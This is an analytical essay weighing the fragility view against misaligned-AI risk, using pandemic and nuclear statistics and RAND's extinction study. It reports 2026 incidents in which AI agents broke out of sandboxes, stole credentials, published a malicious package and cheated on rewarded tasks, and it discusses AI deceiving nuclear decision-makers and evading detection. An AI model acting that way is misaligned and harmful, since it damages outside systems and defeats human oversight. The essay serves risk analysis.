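### Re-running an incident with one thing changed

Courts have to imagine what would have happened without a given factor, but Anthropic could estimate it by restarting a model partway through the record of an incident with one detail changed.

Adding evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to say that it might be real, but barely changed its actions. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, the rate at which it said this rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. When the prompt stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it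 came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but would not have been reliable over a long task.

Anthropic also changed the model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet. The research model that stopped of its own accord may have done so by chance, since it continued its attack in most re-runs.

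Anthropic's four incidents required a misconfiguration that accidentally connected the agents to the internet, but similar incidents have happened without one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. At OpenAI, agents broke out of a sandbox that was supposed to be closed.

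Some of the causes of the agents' conduct lay with their developers. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the same model misbehaved less before this training. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that training had rewarded cheating, and that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to its research model. So people who blame the agents and people who blame the company may be pointing to different stages of the same causal chain.

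### The distance from a catastrophe

None of these incidents involved a pathogen or a nuclear weapon, and the reported harm was small: stolen data and credentials, and the cost of investigating and rebuilding systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them. The companies could also revoke credentials and rebuild machines, but nobody can recall a contagious disease after it spreads or a missile after launch. The closest link to biological weapons comes from Anthropic's simulations, in which the model it had trained on flawed tasks was willing to satisfy an automated grader by giving advice on making such weapons.

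The incidents are also weak evidence of how well society's defences would hold. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but a large share of them had stopped at once early the day before. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know. Nobody can tell how far the attack would have spread if those agents had kept running. The incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the companies had switched off safeguards and instructed the models to attack something. An investigator writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence nevertheless regards the Hugging Face attack as a major warning, and possibly the last.

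### Remedies, by the condition they changed

| Condition | OpenAI's measures | Anthropic's measures |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' conduct | More training against unsafe behaviour; set thresholds for intervening in a training run | Repairing or removing training tasks that reward cheating; more alignment training |
| The test set-up | Stronger isolation; monitoring of agents' reasoning; faster ways to shut down a test | Sealed sandboxes; explicit limits in prompts; checks that tasks are solvable; live monitoring that can block an action |
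| The security of outside systems | Reporting flaws to the software's maker; alerting Hugging Face to stolen credentials | Notifying the affected organisations and helping them to repair weaknesses |

The measures in the first two rows are prevention, since they make an agent less likely to misbehave or to reach anyone if it does. Those in the last row are resilience, where the companies could do little beyond reporting what they had found because much of that work is outside their control. OpenAI can redesign its own tests, but it cannot make everyone keep their credentials secret, and fixing software flaws before attackers find them depends on many other organisations.

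A remedy aimed at one condition can also work by changing another. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The models were unchanged, so the improvement in their conduct came from the set-up. Isolation, by contrast, limits what an agent can reach without changing its behaviour. An agent that still tends to cheat may find the next gap, as OpenAI's agents did in July, two days after the company rebuilt the service they had compromised.

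## The argument that fragility is the real failure

In the incidents of 2026, AI agents entered other people's systems through weaknesses that a human intruder could also have used. People who hold the fragility view expect a much larger disaster to follow the same pattern. Their argument has four premises:

- F1: a catastrophe needs a gap in society's defences.
- F2: other initiators could use the same gap.
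- F3: nobody can prevent every initiator for long.
- F4: people can close the gaps at a bearable cost.

The conclusion is that fragility is the failure to fix first. F1 and F2 are about causes, and restate the point that one weakness can be part of every combination of conditions that produces a catastrophe. F3 and F4 are about what people can do, and the conclusion needs them because a weakness that contributes to every catastrophe might still be impossible to repair. Few writers defend all four premises, and those who come closest disagree about what the weakness is.

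### Where the gap lies

F1 is almost true by definition, since defences that let billions of people die were not good enough. It is informative only if people could have closed the gap in those defences.

Liu and colleagues locate the gap in how societies are built and run. They argue that researchers concentrate on spectacular hazards and neglect both slower weaknesses and exposures such as shared infrastructure, through which a local failure can spread. Some of the vulnerabilities they list come from omission, such as the lack of an asteroid defence, and others from negligence, such as the world's reliance on a few staple crops. Governments create some on purpose. A state that keeps missiles ready to launch on warning, as in the false-warning case, accepts some risk of accidental war because it thinks readiness deters attack.

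Liu and colleagues allow exceptions to F1. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would kill everyone regardless of preparation, and they think a superhuman AI might also be enough by itself. They also list misaligned AI among the intended vulnerabilities, alongside the missiles. F1 is then true of AI only because the initiator is counted as part of the gap, so F1 gives no reason to repair hospitals before dealing with AI.

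Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), locates the gap in the limited power of governments to stop people from doing terrible things. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

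- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone opposes;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake;
- people have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

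Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first few cities were destroyed, states might have confiscated glass and batteries and put everyone under surveillance. Otherwise, law and order might have collapsed.

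The thought experiment appeals to people who hold the fragility view because its world is devastated without any AI. But that world is vulnerable because it cannot restrain a small number of people, and better hospitals and larger stockpiles would not have saved it.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and argues that physics alone does not determine which world we live in. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can respond to it. A technology that would ruin one society might therefore be manageable in another with better defences.

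### How soon another initiator would act

F2 matters only if another initiator is likely to use the gap fairly soon, and with similar results. For pandemics, we can check this against the historical record. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, before modern medicine changed how outbreaks end. It measures each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year relative to the world's population, and fits a curve to show how quickly epidemics become rarer as intensity rises. It then combines the curve with the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019 to estimate present-day risk.

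On these estimates, a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once in 59 years, and one as intense as the influenza of 1918 about once in 400 years, with a 95 per cent range of 332 to 489 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider plausible within decades, a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 would occur once in 127 years. These figures predate the journal's *Correction for Marani et al.* (2023). They also depend heavily on what counts as a similar event. Marani and colleagues estimated a 38 per cent chance that a person living a hundred years would experience a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 would have been without countermeasures. *In silico prediction of pathogen's pandemic potential* (Jones, Beitelshees and colleagues, 2024) puts the lifetime chance of an event similar to COVID-19 at about 17 per cent.

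Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, used computer simulations of outbreaks instead of fitting a curve to past ones. They estimated a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that kills as many people as COVID-19, and warned of substantial uncertainty about the rarest and worst events. *When models and reality clash* (2024), by REPPARE at the University of Leeds, argues that such estimates are too pessimistic because better detection has made outbreaks seem more common, while better healthcare has made infectious diseases less deadly.

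Even if the critics are wrong, all these figures concern pandemics that kill millions, while the pathogen case involves billions of deaths. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. Averages over the past century depend heavily on one event. According to *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, including the 1918 influenza raised one widely cited estimate of yearly deaths almost tenfold.

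The curve fitted by Marani and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how rare a natural version of the pathogen case would be. At the severe end, the chance of exceeding a given intensity is inversely proportional to that intensity raised to the power 0.71, so a pandemic ten times as intense is about five times as rare. A disease that killed a quarter of humanity in a year would be about 44 times as intense as the 1918 influenza and about 15 times as rare, occurring roughly once in 6,000 years. This extrapolates far beyond anything in the record, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

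Nature is therefore a poor substitute for the AI in the pathogen case. A closer substitute would be a state or group that deliberately released something worse than nature produces. One example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) discusses at length. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. It had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but its attacks had limited success.

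Forecasts of engineered pandemics rest on judgement because there are too few such cases to calculate a frequency. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 people with strong records in forecasting contests. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain levels of biological skill. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is again far below billions.

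Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the yearly chance had been constant at 1 per cent, the probability of such a run would have been 44 per cent, and at 3.6 per cent a year it would have been 5 per cent. The record therefore rules out very high rates but fits anything from almost zero to about 3 per cent. Experts can also consider near misses and current politics. In another Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert gave a chance of about 5 per cent that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median skilled forecaster gave 1 per cent.

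| Event | Method | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Historical record (Marani and colleagues) | 1.7% |
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Simulation (Madhav and colleagues) | 2–3% |
| Pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | Historical record (Marani and colleagues) | 0.25% |
| Natural pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity in a year | Extrapolation from the same curve | About 0.02% |
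| Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Expert survey | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more skilled AI |
| Any use of nuclear weapons in war | No case in 81 years | 0 to about 3.6% |
| Nuclear war, over 10 million deaths | Surveys of forecasters and experts | 0.05–0.25% |

F2 is stronger in the false-warning case, because a war started by a faulty sensor could be just as destructive as one started by an AI. In the pathogen case, poor preparation will probably allow some other cause to start a pandemic within decades, but that pandemic is much more likely to kill millions than billions.

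### Whether prevention can last

New diseases will keep passing from animals to people, so F3 is clearly true of natural pathogens. For human initiators, Bostrom offers a numerical argument. He imagines a new technology that lets individuals kill on a large scale, and that devastates civilisation if enough people are willing to use it. Nobody knows in advance whether that would take one person or several hundred thousand. Halving the number of willing people prevents the devastation only if the threshold lies between the new number and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. Bostrom gives the same estimate.

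This argument applies to technologies that many people can use. Bostrom notes that screening people works better while a technology is confined to a few specialised laboratories. Only a few companies can currently build the most capable AI systems, so preventing a misaligned one is more like vetting laboratory staff than finding every potential mass murderer.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are the longest real test of F3, and they have partly succeeded. When Bostrom wrote in 2019, nine states had nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group or other non-state actor was believed ever to have had one. But these efforts did not stop those nine states, and they left large arsenals in place. The world's stock peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Non-proliferation has done a lot to prevent nuclear terrorism but much less to prevent the false-warning case.

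In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that this success took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions on access would therefore delay the spread of advanced AI by a few months at most, and a cheaper training method could make them ineffective.

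Kapoor and Narayanan write about people who misuse AI, and their point applies only partly to misaligned AI. Some governments seek a bomb, but no company wants a system that escapes its control. If one developer found a reliable way to avoid building such a system, its rivals would have a reason to copy the method.

Competition could still lead people to take a known risk of catastrophe. Before the first nuclear test, scientists working on the American bomb checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom thinks that if they had found a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter, their leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

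F3 also does not make temporary prevention pointless. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. A ten-year delay is valuable mainly if people use it to build defences.

### The price of closing the gaps

Kapoor and Narayanan make the most direct case for F4, and their main evidence comes from computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, they caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers could take down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and releasing repairs faster, and society did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than unaided experts have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because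 defenders have better access to their own systems.

People who see fragility as the real failure argue that society can also make biological attacks harder to carry out. To make a weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

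The comparison with computer security has limits. Defenders could learn from attacks that succeeded, but a sufficiently bad pandemic might not leave time to learn. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They call resilience far less burdensome than strict non-proliferation, but don't give its total cost. The attackers in their examples are human, and a more capable AI might be harder to stop.

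Resilience is also politically difficult. It requires legislators, several agencies and many local organisations to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the United States government does this badly. Even a cheap measure can go undone for decades. This weakens F4 as a practical premise, although the same kind of government would also have to enforce any limits on AI.

Bostrom doubts F4 for some technologies. He thinks effective protection against nuclear weapons may never be possible, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable. His general remedies are therefore policing good enough to stop almost any individual attack, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. For the policing, he describes everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while software scans for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1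 per cent of world output. The loss of freedom would be a greater drawback than the expense. Bostrom accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and he gives no overall verdict on whether the world should adopt it.

Both remedies stop people from acting, so they are forms of prevention rather than resilience. The best-known theory of a vulnerable world therefore gives little support to resilience, the policy usually associated with the fragility view. Schonger supports resilience more directly in *AI alignment is not enough*, arguing that the threat that destroys humanity is likely to be one that people did not foresee. Schonger therefore favours general abilities such as producing vaccines quickly. This argument supports pursuing resilience alongside work on AI, which Schonger also takes seriously, but not putting resilience first.

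### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen agrees that the world is vulnerable but gives AI a much larger role. He argues that a deep understanding of nature often helps people both cure diseases and build weapons. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics as well as to nuclear weapons. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks and could also act in the physical world. Nielsen expects it to speed up science so much that it may uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to kill most of humanity.

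He thinks training a system to refuse dangerous requests would not solve this problem for long, because armies and some open-source developers will want systems without such limits, and others will remove the limits from systems that have them. He cites a 2023 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give more help with pandemic agents.

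Nielsen therefore thinks that the power AI confers matters more than whether an AI goes rogue, though he does not deny that one might. He complains that people who find a rogue AI implausible dismiss the whole danger, while people who find it plausible concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He concedes that alignment research reduces some risks, but argues that it also makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

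This charge has some merit, because alignment researchers helped develop the training methods that made chatbots follow instructions, which made them far more useful as products. But the charge depends on the assumption that companies would move more slowly if their systems were less reliable. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this effect is limited, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed very capable models that still tended to cheat. If companies build powerful systems anyway, less alignment research would leave the world with equally dangerous systems and less control over them.

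Defence also depends on alignment. A government that uses AI to detect outbreaks or repair software needs a system that follows instructions and reports the results honestly. Without such systems, the gaps that concern Nielsen would be harder to close. Some alignment research, such as testing models for deception, can also give a company a reason to delay a product.

Nielsen's point about where extra money should go still holds despite these replies. AI companies already have a commercial reason to pay for much of the work that makes their systems reliable. They have little reason to pay for measures that keep dangerous technologies from spreading, so extra money from a foundation or government might achieve more there. This can be true even if alignment research does more good than harm.

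Nielsen's argument also changes the meaning of F2. The fragility view usually treats AI as one of many initiators that could use the same gap. If Nielsen is right, AI also makes many of the others far more dangerous, because it would give a group like Aum Shinrikyo the competence it lacked. He writes that "It's the existence of ASI which is the problem here", whether or not any single system is aligned, and he expects what individuals can do to increase sharply unless they are denied access to what these systems produce. If so, there is reason both to harden the world and to limit who can build and use the most powerful AI, even when it does exactly what its users ask.

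## How much harm an AI could do through pandemics and nuclear war

An AI that deliberately exploited the world's existing weaknesses could do great damage, but people disagree about whether it could kill everyone. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of that question, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to assess whether an AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would try.

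Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team examined how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. They did not count a disaster that left survivors, however many people it killed.

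### Nuclear war and famine

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team supposed that an AI could launch them all. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the AI chose the targets with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

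The comparison with the meteor is the weakest step, because much less ash might still ruin harvests worldwide. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter. In a 2022 article in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate that more than 2 billion people would starve to death after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

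Those figures assume that countries stop trading food, and they depend heavily on how much soot rises high enough to stay aloft. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found too little soot at that height to cause a nuclear winter. Other researchers objected that the group had assumed too little fuel in the burning cities. Famine deaths could be far lower if the Los Alamos group is right, but even under Xia and colleagues' estimates, more than 2 billion people would survive the larger war.

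Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* sees a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century from nuclear war followed by global famine. This is largely consistent with RAND's conclusion, since Vermeer writes only that a nuclear war would "most likely" leave survivors. For the false-warning case, the research suggests that billions of deaths are a serious possibility but extinction is unlikely.

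### AI in nuclear command and warning

The RAND team described three ways in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons:

- a government deliberately gives AI a part in nuclear decisions;
- an AI deceives the people who can order a launch, either with "soft" disinformation about an enemy's intentions or with "hard" disinformation such as manipulated technical data;
- an AI gains unauthorised control of nuclear systems at a time when safeguards are weak, most likely through computer networks.

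The false-warning case is an example of hard disinformation. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, responded to the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It points out that Vermeer's team considered both deception and unauthorised control serious risks, and declined to call them existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

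False warnings also occur without AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. A capable AI could fake a warning that looked like the attack leaders expected, whereas a faulty sensor would do so only by chance. So an accident is not a full substitute for the AI as a cause of war, even though the resulting wars would be similar.

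In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement mainly addresses the first of RAND's three possibilities. It does little about deception, because a leader misled by false data would still be a human making the decision.

AI might also make leaders more likely to make mistakes, even without deceiving them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond to a crisis. Lack of time is already the main vulnerability in the false-warning case. The report also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An officer who had watched a warning system perform well for years might find it harder to doubt its alarm, as Petrov did. For systems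 close to nuclear weapons, the report recommends independent review, records that auditors can check, and tests of how people behave when using the system. These measures would help against software faults as well as misaligned AI.

### Pathogens and the problem of survivors

Vermeer's team considered a pandemic a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war. Even so, a pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave more than 800,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors worldwide could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of people.

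The team nevertheless thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The greater obstacle is that some people would never catch it, because communities would isolate themselves. If only one person in a thousand escaped infection, about 8 million would survive, even if the disease killed everyone it infected. The AI would have to find these communities and kill them by other means. Vermeer's team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

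The team acknowledged that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived at first for humanity to recover, because a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. They also noted that an attacker who combined routes would need each one to do less harm. Estimates that consider pandemics and nuclear war separately may therefore understate the danger from an opponent that could use both.

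### Whether AI makes a biological attack easier

The pathogen case requires someone or something to produce and release an exceptionally dangerous pathogen, but it doesn't require the AI to hunt down survivors. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, reviews the mixed evidence on whether AI helps with making and releasing such a pathogen.

AI models do well on written tests. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced a test of practical virology problems that scientists usually learn to solve through years of laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it.

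In a real laboratory, however, a language model made no significant difference to how many novices completed core biology tasks. The non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted five tasks. Some could use a leading language model from mid-2025, and the others could use the internet but no AI. Only 5 to 7 per cent of either group completed the three core tasks. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

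This trial is better evidence about real attacks than a written test, because the participants had to do the work by hand. But if the two groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have detected a large benefit from AI but might easily have missed a moderate one. Developers have released much more capable models since the trial.

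Google and Anthropic have both asked specialists to seek their models' help with biological threats. In general, the models sped up experts' work but misled novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily and by giving advice that lacked detail or judgement. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed also worried more about skilled attackers than about beginners. The companies have become more cautious too. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic said it did not know how far the help it measured in tests would carry over to the real world.

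Past biological attacks are too few to show whether ignorance or something else usually stops would-be attackers. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, counts fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This suggests that people with the skills rarely have the motive. A misaligned AI could have both, so the rarity of past attacks is less reassuring about AI than about people.

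Almost all of these tests measure how much AI helps a person. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes two broad paths to catastrophe. People could use powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. The trial with novices concerns the first path. On the second, the AI would already have the knowledge but would need a way to act in the physical world, which the trial did not examine. RAND's team thought it would need either human helpers or robots that could do many kinds of work. Automated laboratories are beginning to reduce the need for manual work, but at the time of Transformer's review they could not carry out complex biological work from start to finish.

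The evidence is weakest for an attack on the scale of the pathogen case. Experts told Transformer they doubted that even the best virologists could yet create a pathogen that was highly contagious, lethal and able to spread undetected. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, could not say how far off that ability was and found the uncertainty very worrying. When experts forecast that more skilled AI would make human-caused epidemics more likely, they were considering far smaller outbreaks. Their forecasts are a reason to expect AI to make serious attacks more likely, but they don't show that it can already help anyone kill billions.

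### Heating the planet

RAND's third route was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate to cause harm. Vermeer's team did not think faster warming from carbon dioxide could cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make other gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the plastic people produce each year, would make the Earth uninhabitable.

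This would leave no refuge, so even isolated communities could not escape it. The team called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone attempting it would have to produce chemicals on an enormous scale and hide both the purpose and the effects from international monitors.

The clearest physical threat of extinction in the study is the one in which AI has the least obvious role. This supports the fragility view's claim that the danger does not depend on AI, although human attackers would find it just as hard to keep such a project secret.

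### The four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that in all three scenarios, an AI could cause extinction only if it met four conditions: it aimed to do so, it controlled the physical systems that create the threat, it could persuade or deceive people into helping it and could avoid detection, and it could keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

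The pathogen and false-warning cases demand much less.

| Capability | To kill everyone | Pathogen case | False-warning case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Extinction, pursued to the end | Any goal that a release would serve | Any goal that a false alarm would serve |
| Control of physical systems | Extensive and lasting | Enough for one release, possibly through human helpers | None over weapons; influence over the data leaders see |
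| Deceiving people | Until too few are left to resist | Until the release | For the minutes in which leaders decide |
| Operating without people | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

The fourth capability makes the greatest difference. AI systems run on electricity, data centres and spare parts that people supply. If a pandemic killed most of those people, the infrastructure would almost certainly shut down, and the AI could not go on to attack the survivors. This dependence protects humanity from extinction, but not the people who die in the first wave. It may also fail to deter an AI that does not value its own survival or does not foresee the shutdown.

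RAND has also studied a smaller disaster of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer co-wrote the paper, so his doubts about extinction evidently did not lead him to dismiss rogue AI as a problem for governments to prepare for.

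### How far the method supports the conclusion

A study of three routes can show that one is dangerous without ruling out others. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those three, and that we cannot reliably predict the plans of something much more intelligent than us. A commenter on the Observatory's article replied that even such an AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should first name a strategy the study missed.

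Nobody can assess a method of attack that nobody has described, and critics could cite unknown methods to defend any level of alarm. But the history of technology gives little reason to think that people in 2025 could list every way to cause a global disaster. The study's conclusion that extinction requires an intention to cause it also depends on which three scenarios it examined. None of them resembles, for example, an AI-run industry that expands until it has taken over the world's farmland and water, which could kill people unintentionally.

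The study's hypothesis was that AI is not *conclusively* a threat, so an uncertain result, like the one for pathogens, does not refute it. The same facts are equally compatible with the opposite hypothesis, that nobody can conclusively rule out extinction. The study is more useful for understanding the obstacles an AI would face than for judging whether it could overcome them.

Some of these obstacles may not last. An AI would need human helpers, and human maintainers afterwards, only because of the limits of robots. The Observatory suggests that sufficiently capable robots may not be far off, and that in the meantime an AI could hire people. Hiring people would help with an initial attack but not with survival after most people had died, so the fourth capability depends most on progress in robotics. The isolation of remote communities and the number of people on Earth will remain obstacles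 for longer.

The study also considers only whether an AI could kill everyone directly. The Observatory replies that an AI could take control without mass killing and decide humanity's fate later, a possibility that RAND's calculations of warheads and survivors do not address.

Forecasts of extinction cover every route, known or unknown, but they rest on judgement. The Lancet commission took its figures on AI from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which people with strong records in prediction put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent and AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. Anderson contrasts these figures with the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and in September 2026 put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Vermeer's team doubted that such numbers were much use to policymakers, so they studied mechanisms instead. The gap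 between 0.4 and 10 per cent supports their doubt, but it is no reason to prefer the lowest estimate.

### Destroying ourselves without AI

Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say an AI could kill everyone, but that people could also destroy themselves without its help. He recommends smaller nuclear arsenals, better pandemic surveillance, and restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases. He opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution because, he argues, people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

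His study supports the remark about self-destruction better for catastrophes than for extinction. A government, a terrorist group or an accident could start a war or a pandemic that kills a very large number of people. But if extinction requires an actor who intends it, conceals the plan and keeps killing after society collapses, then accidents and nature could not take the AI's place on these three routes. Very few human groups would want extinction, and they would depend on the people they were killing as much as an AI would. The claim that others could exploit the same gap is therefore weakest for extinction.

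AI may contribute to lesser catastrophes mostly by making existing dangers worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) says that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". On that view, a government that improves its pandemic surveillance is also better protected against AI-assisted attacks, but it would have to revise its plans as AI made attacks faster or more frequent.

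Cutting nuclear arsenals would not reduce the harm in proportion to the number of warheads removed, unless the cuts were very deep. India and Pakistan have only a few hundred warheads between them, yet Xia and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war between the two countries could starve more than 2 billion people. Cuts would also do little to prevent a launch based on a false warning if the remaining missiles stayed on high alert, because leaders would have no more time to check the warning.

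Current politics make deep cuts unlikely in any case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to disaster. Its 2026 statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, describes the major powers as increasingly aggressive and says that hard-won international understandings are collapsing. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for disarmament in both the nuclear and the AI arms race. It also asks governments to forbid fully automated self-improvement of AI systems unless people can monitor it and halt it if necessary. Vermeer's list contains no comparable limit on AI, although one would make it less likely that anyone builds a system that has the objective of extinction and no longer needs people, which are the first and fourth of his team's conditions.

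## The argument that misaligned AI is a separate danger

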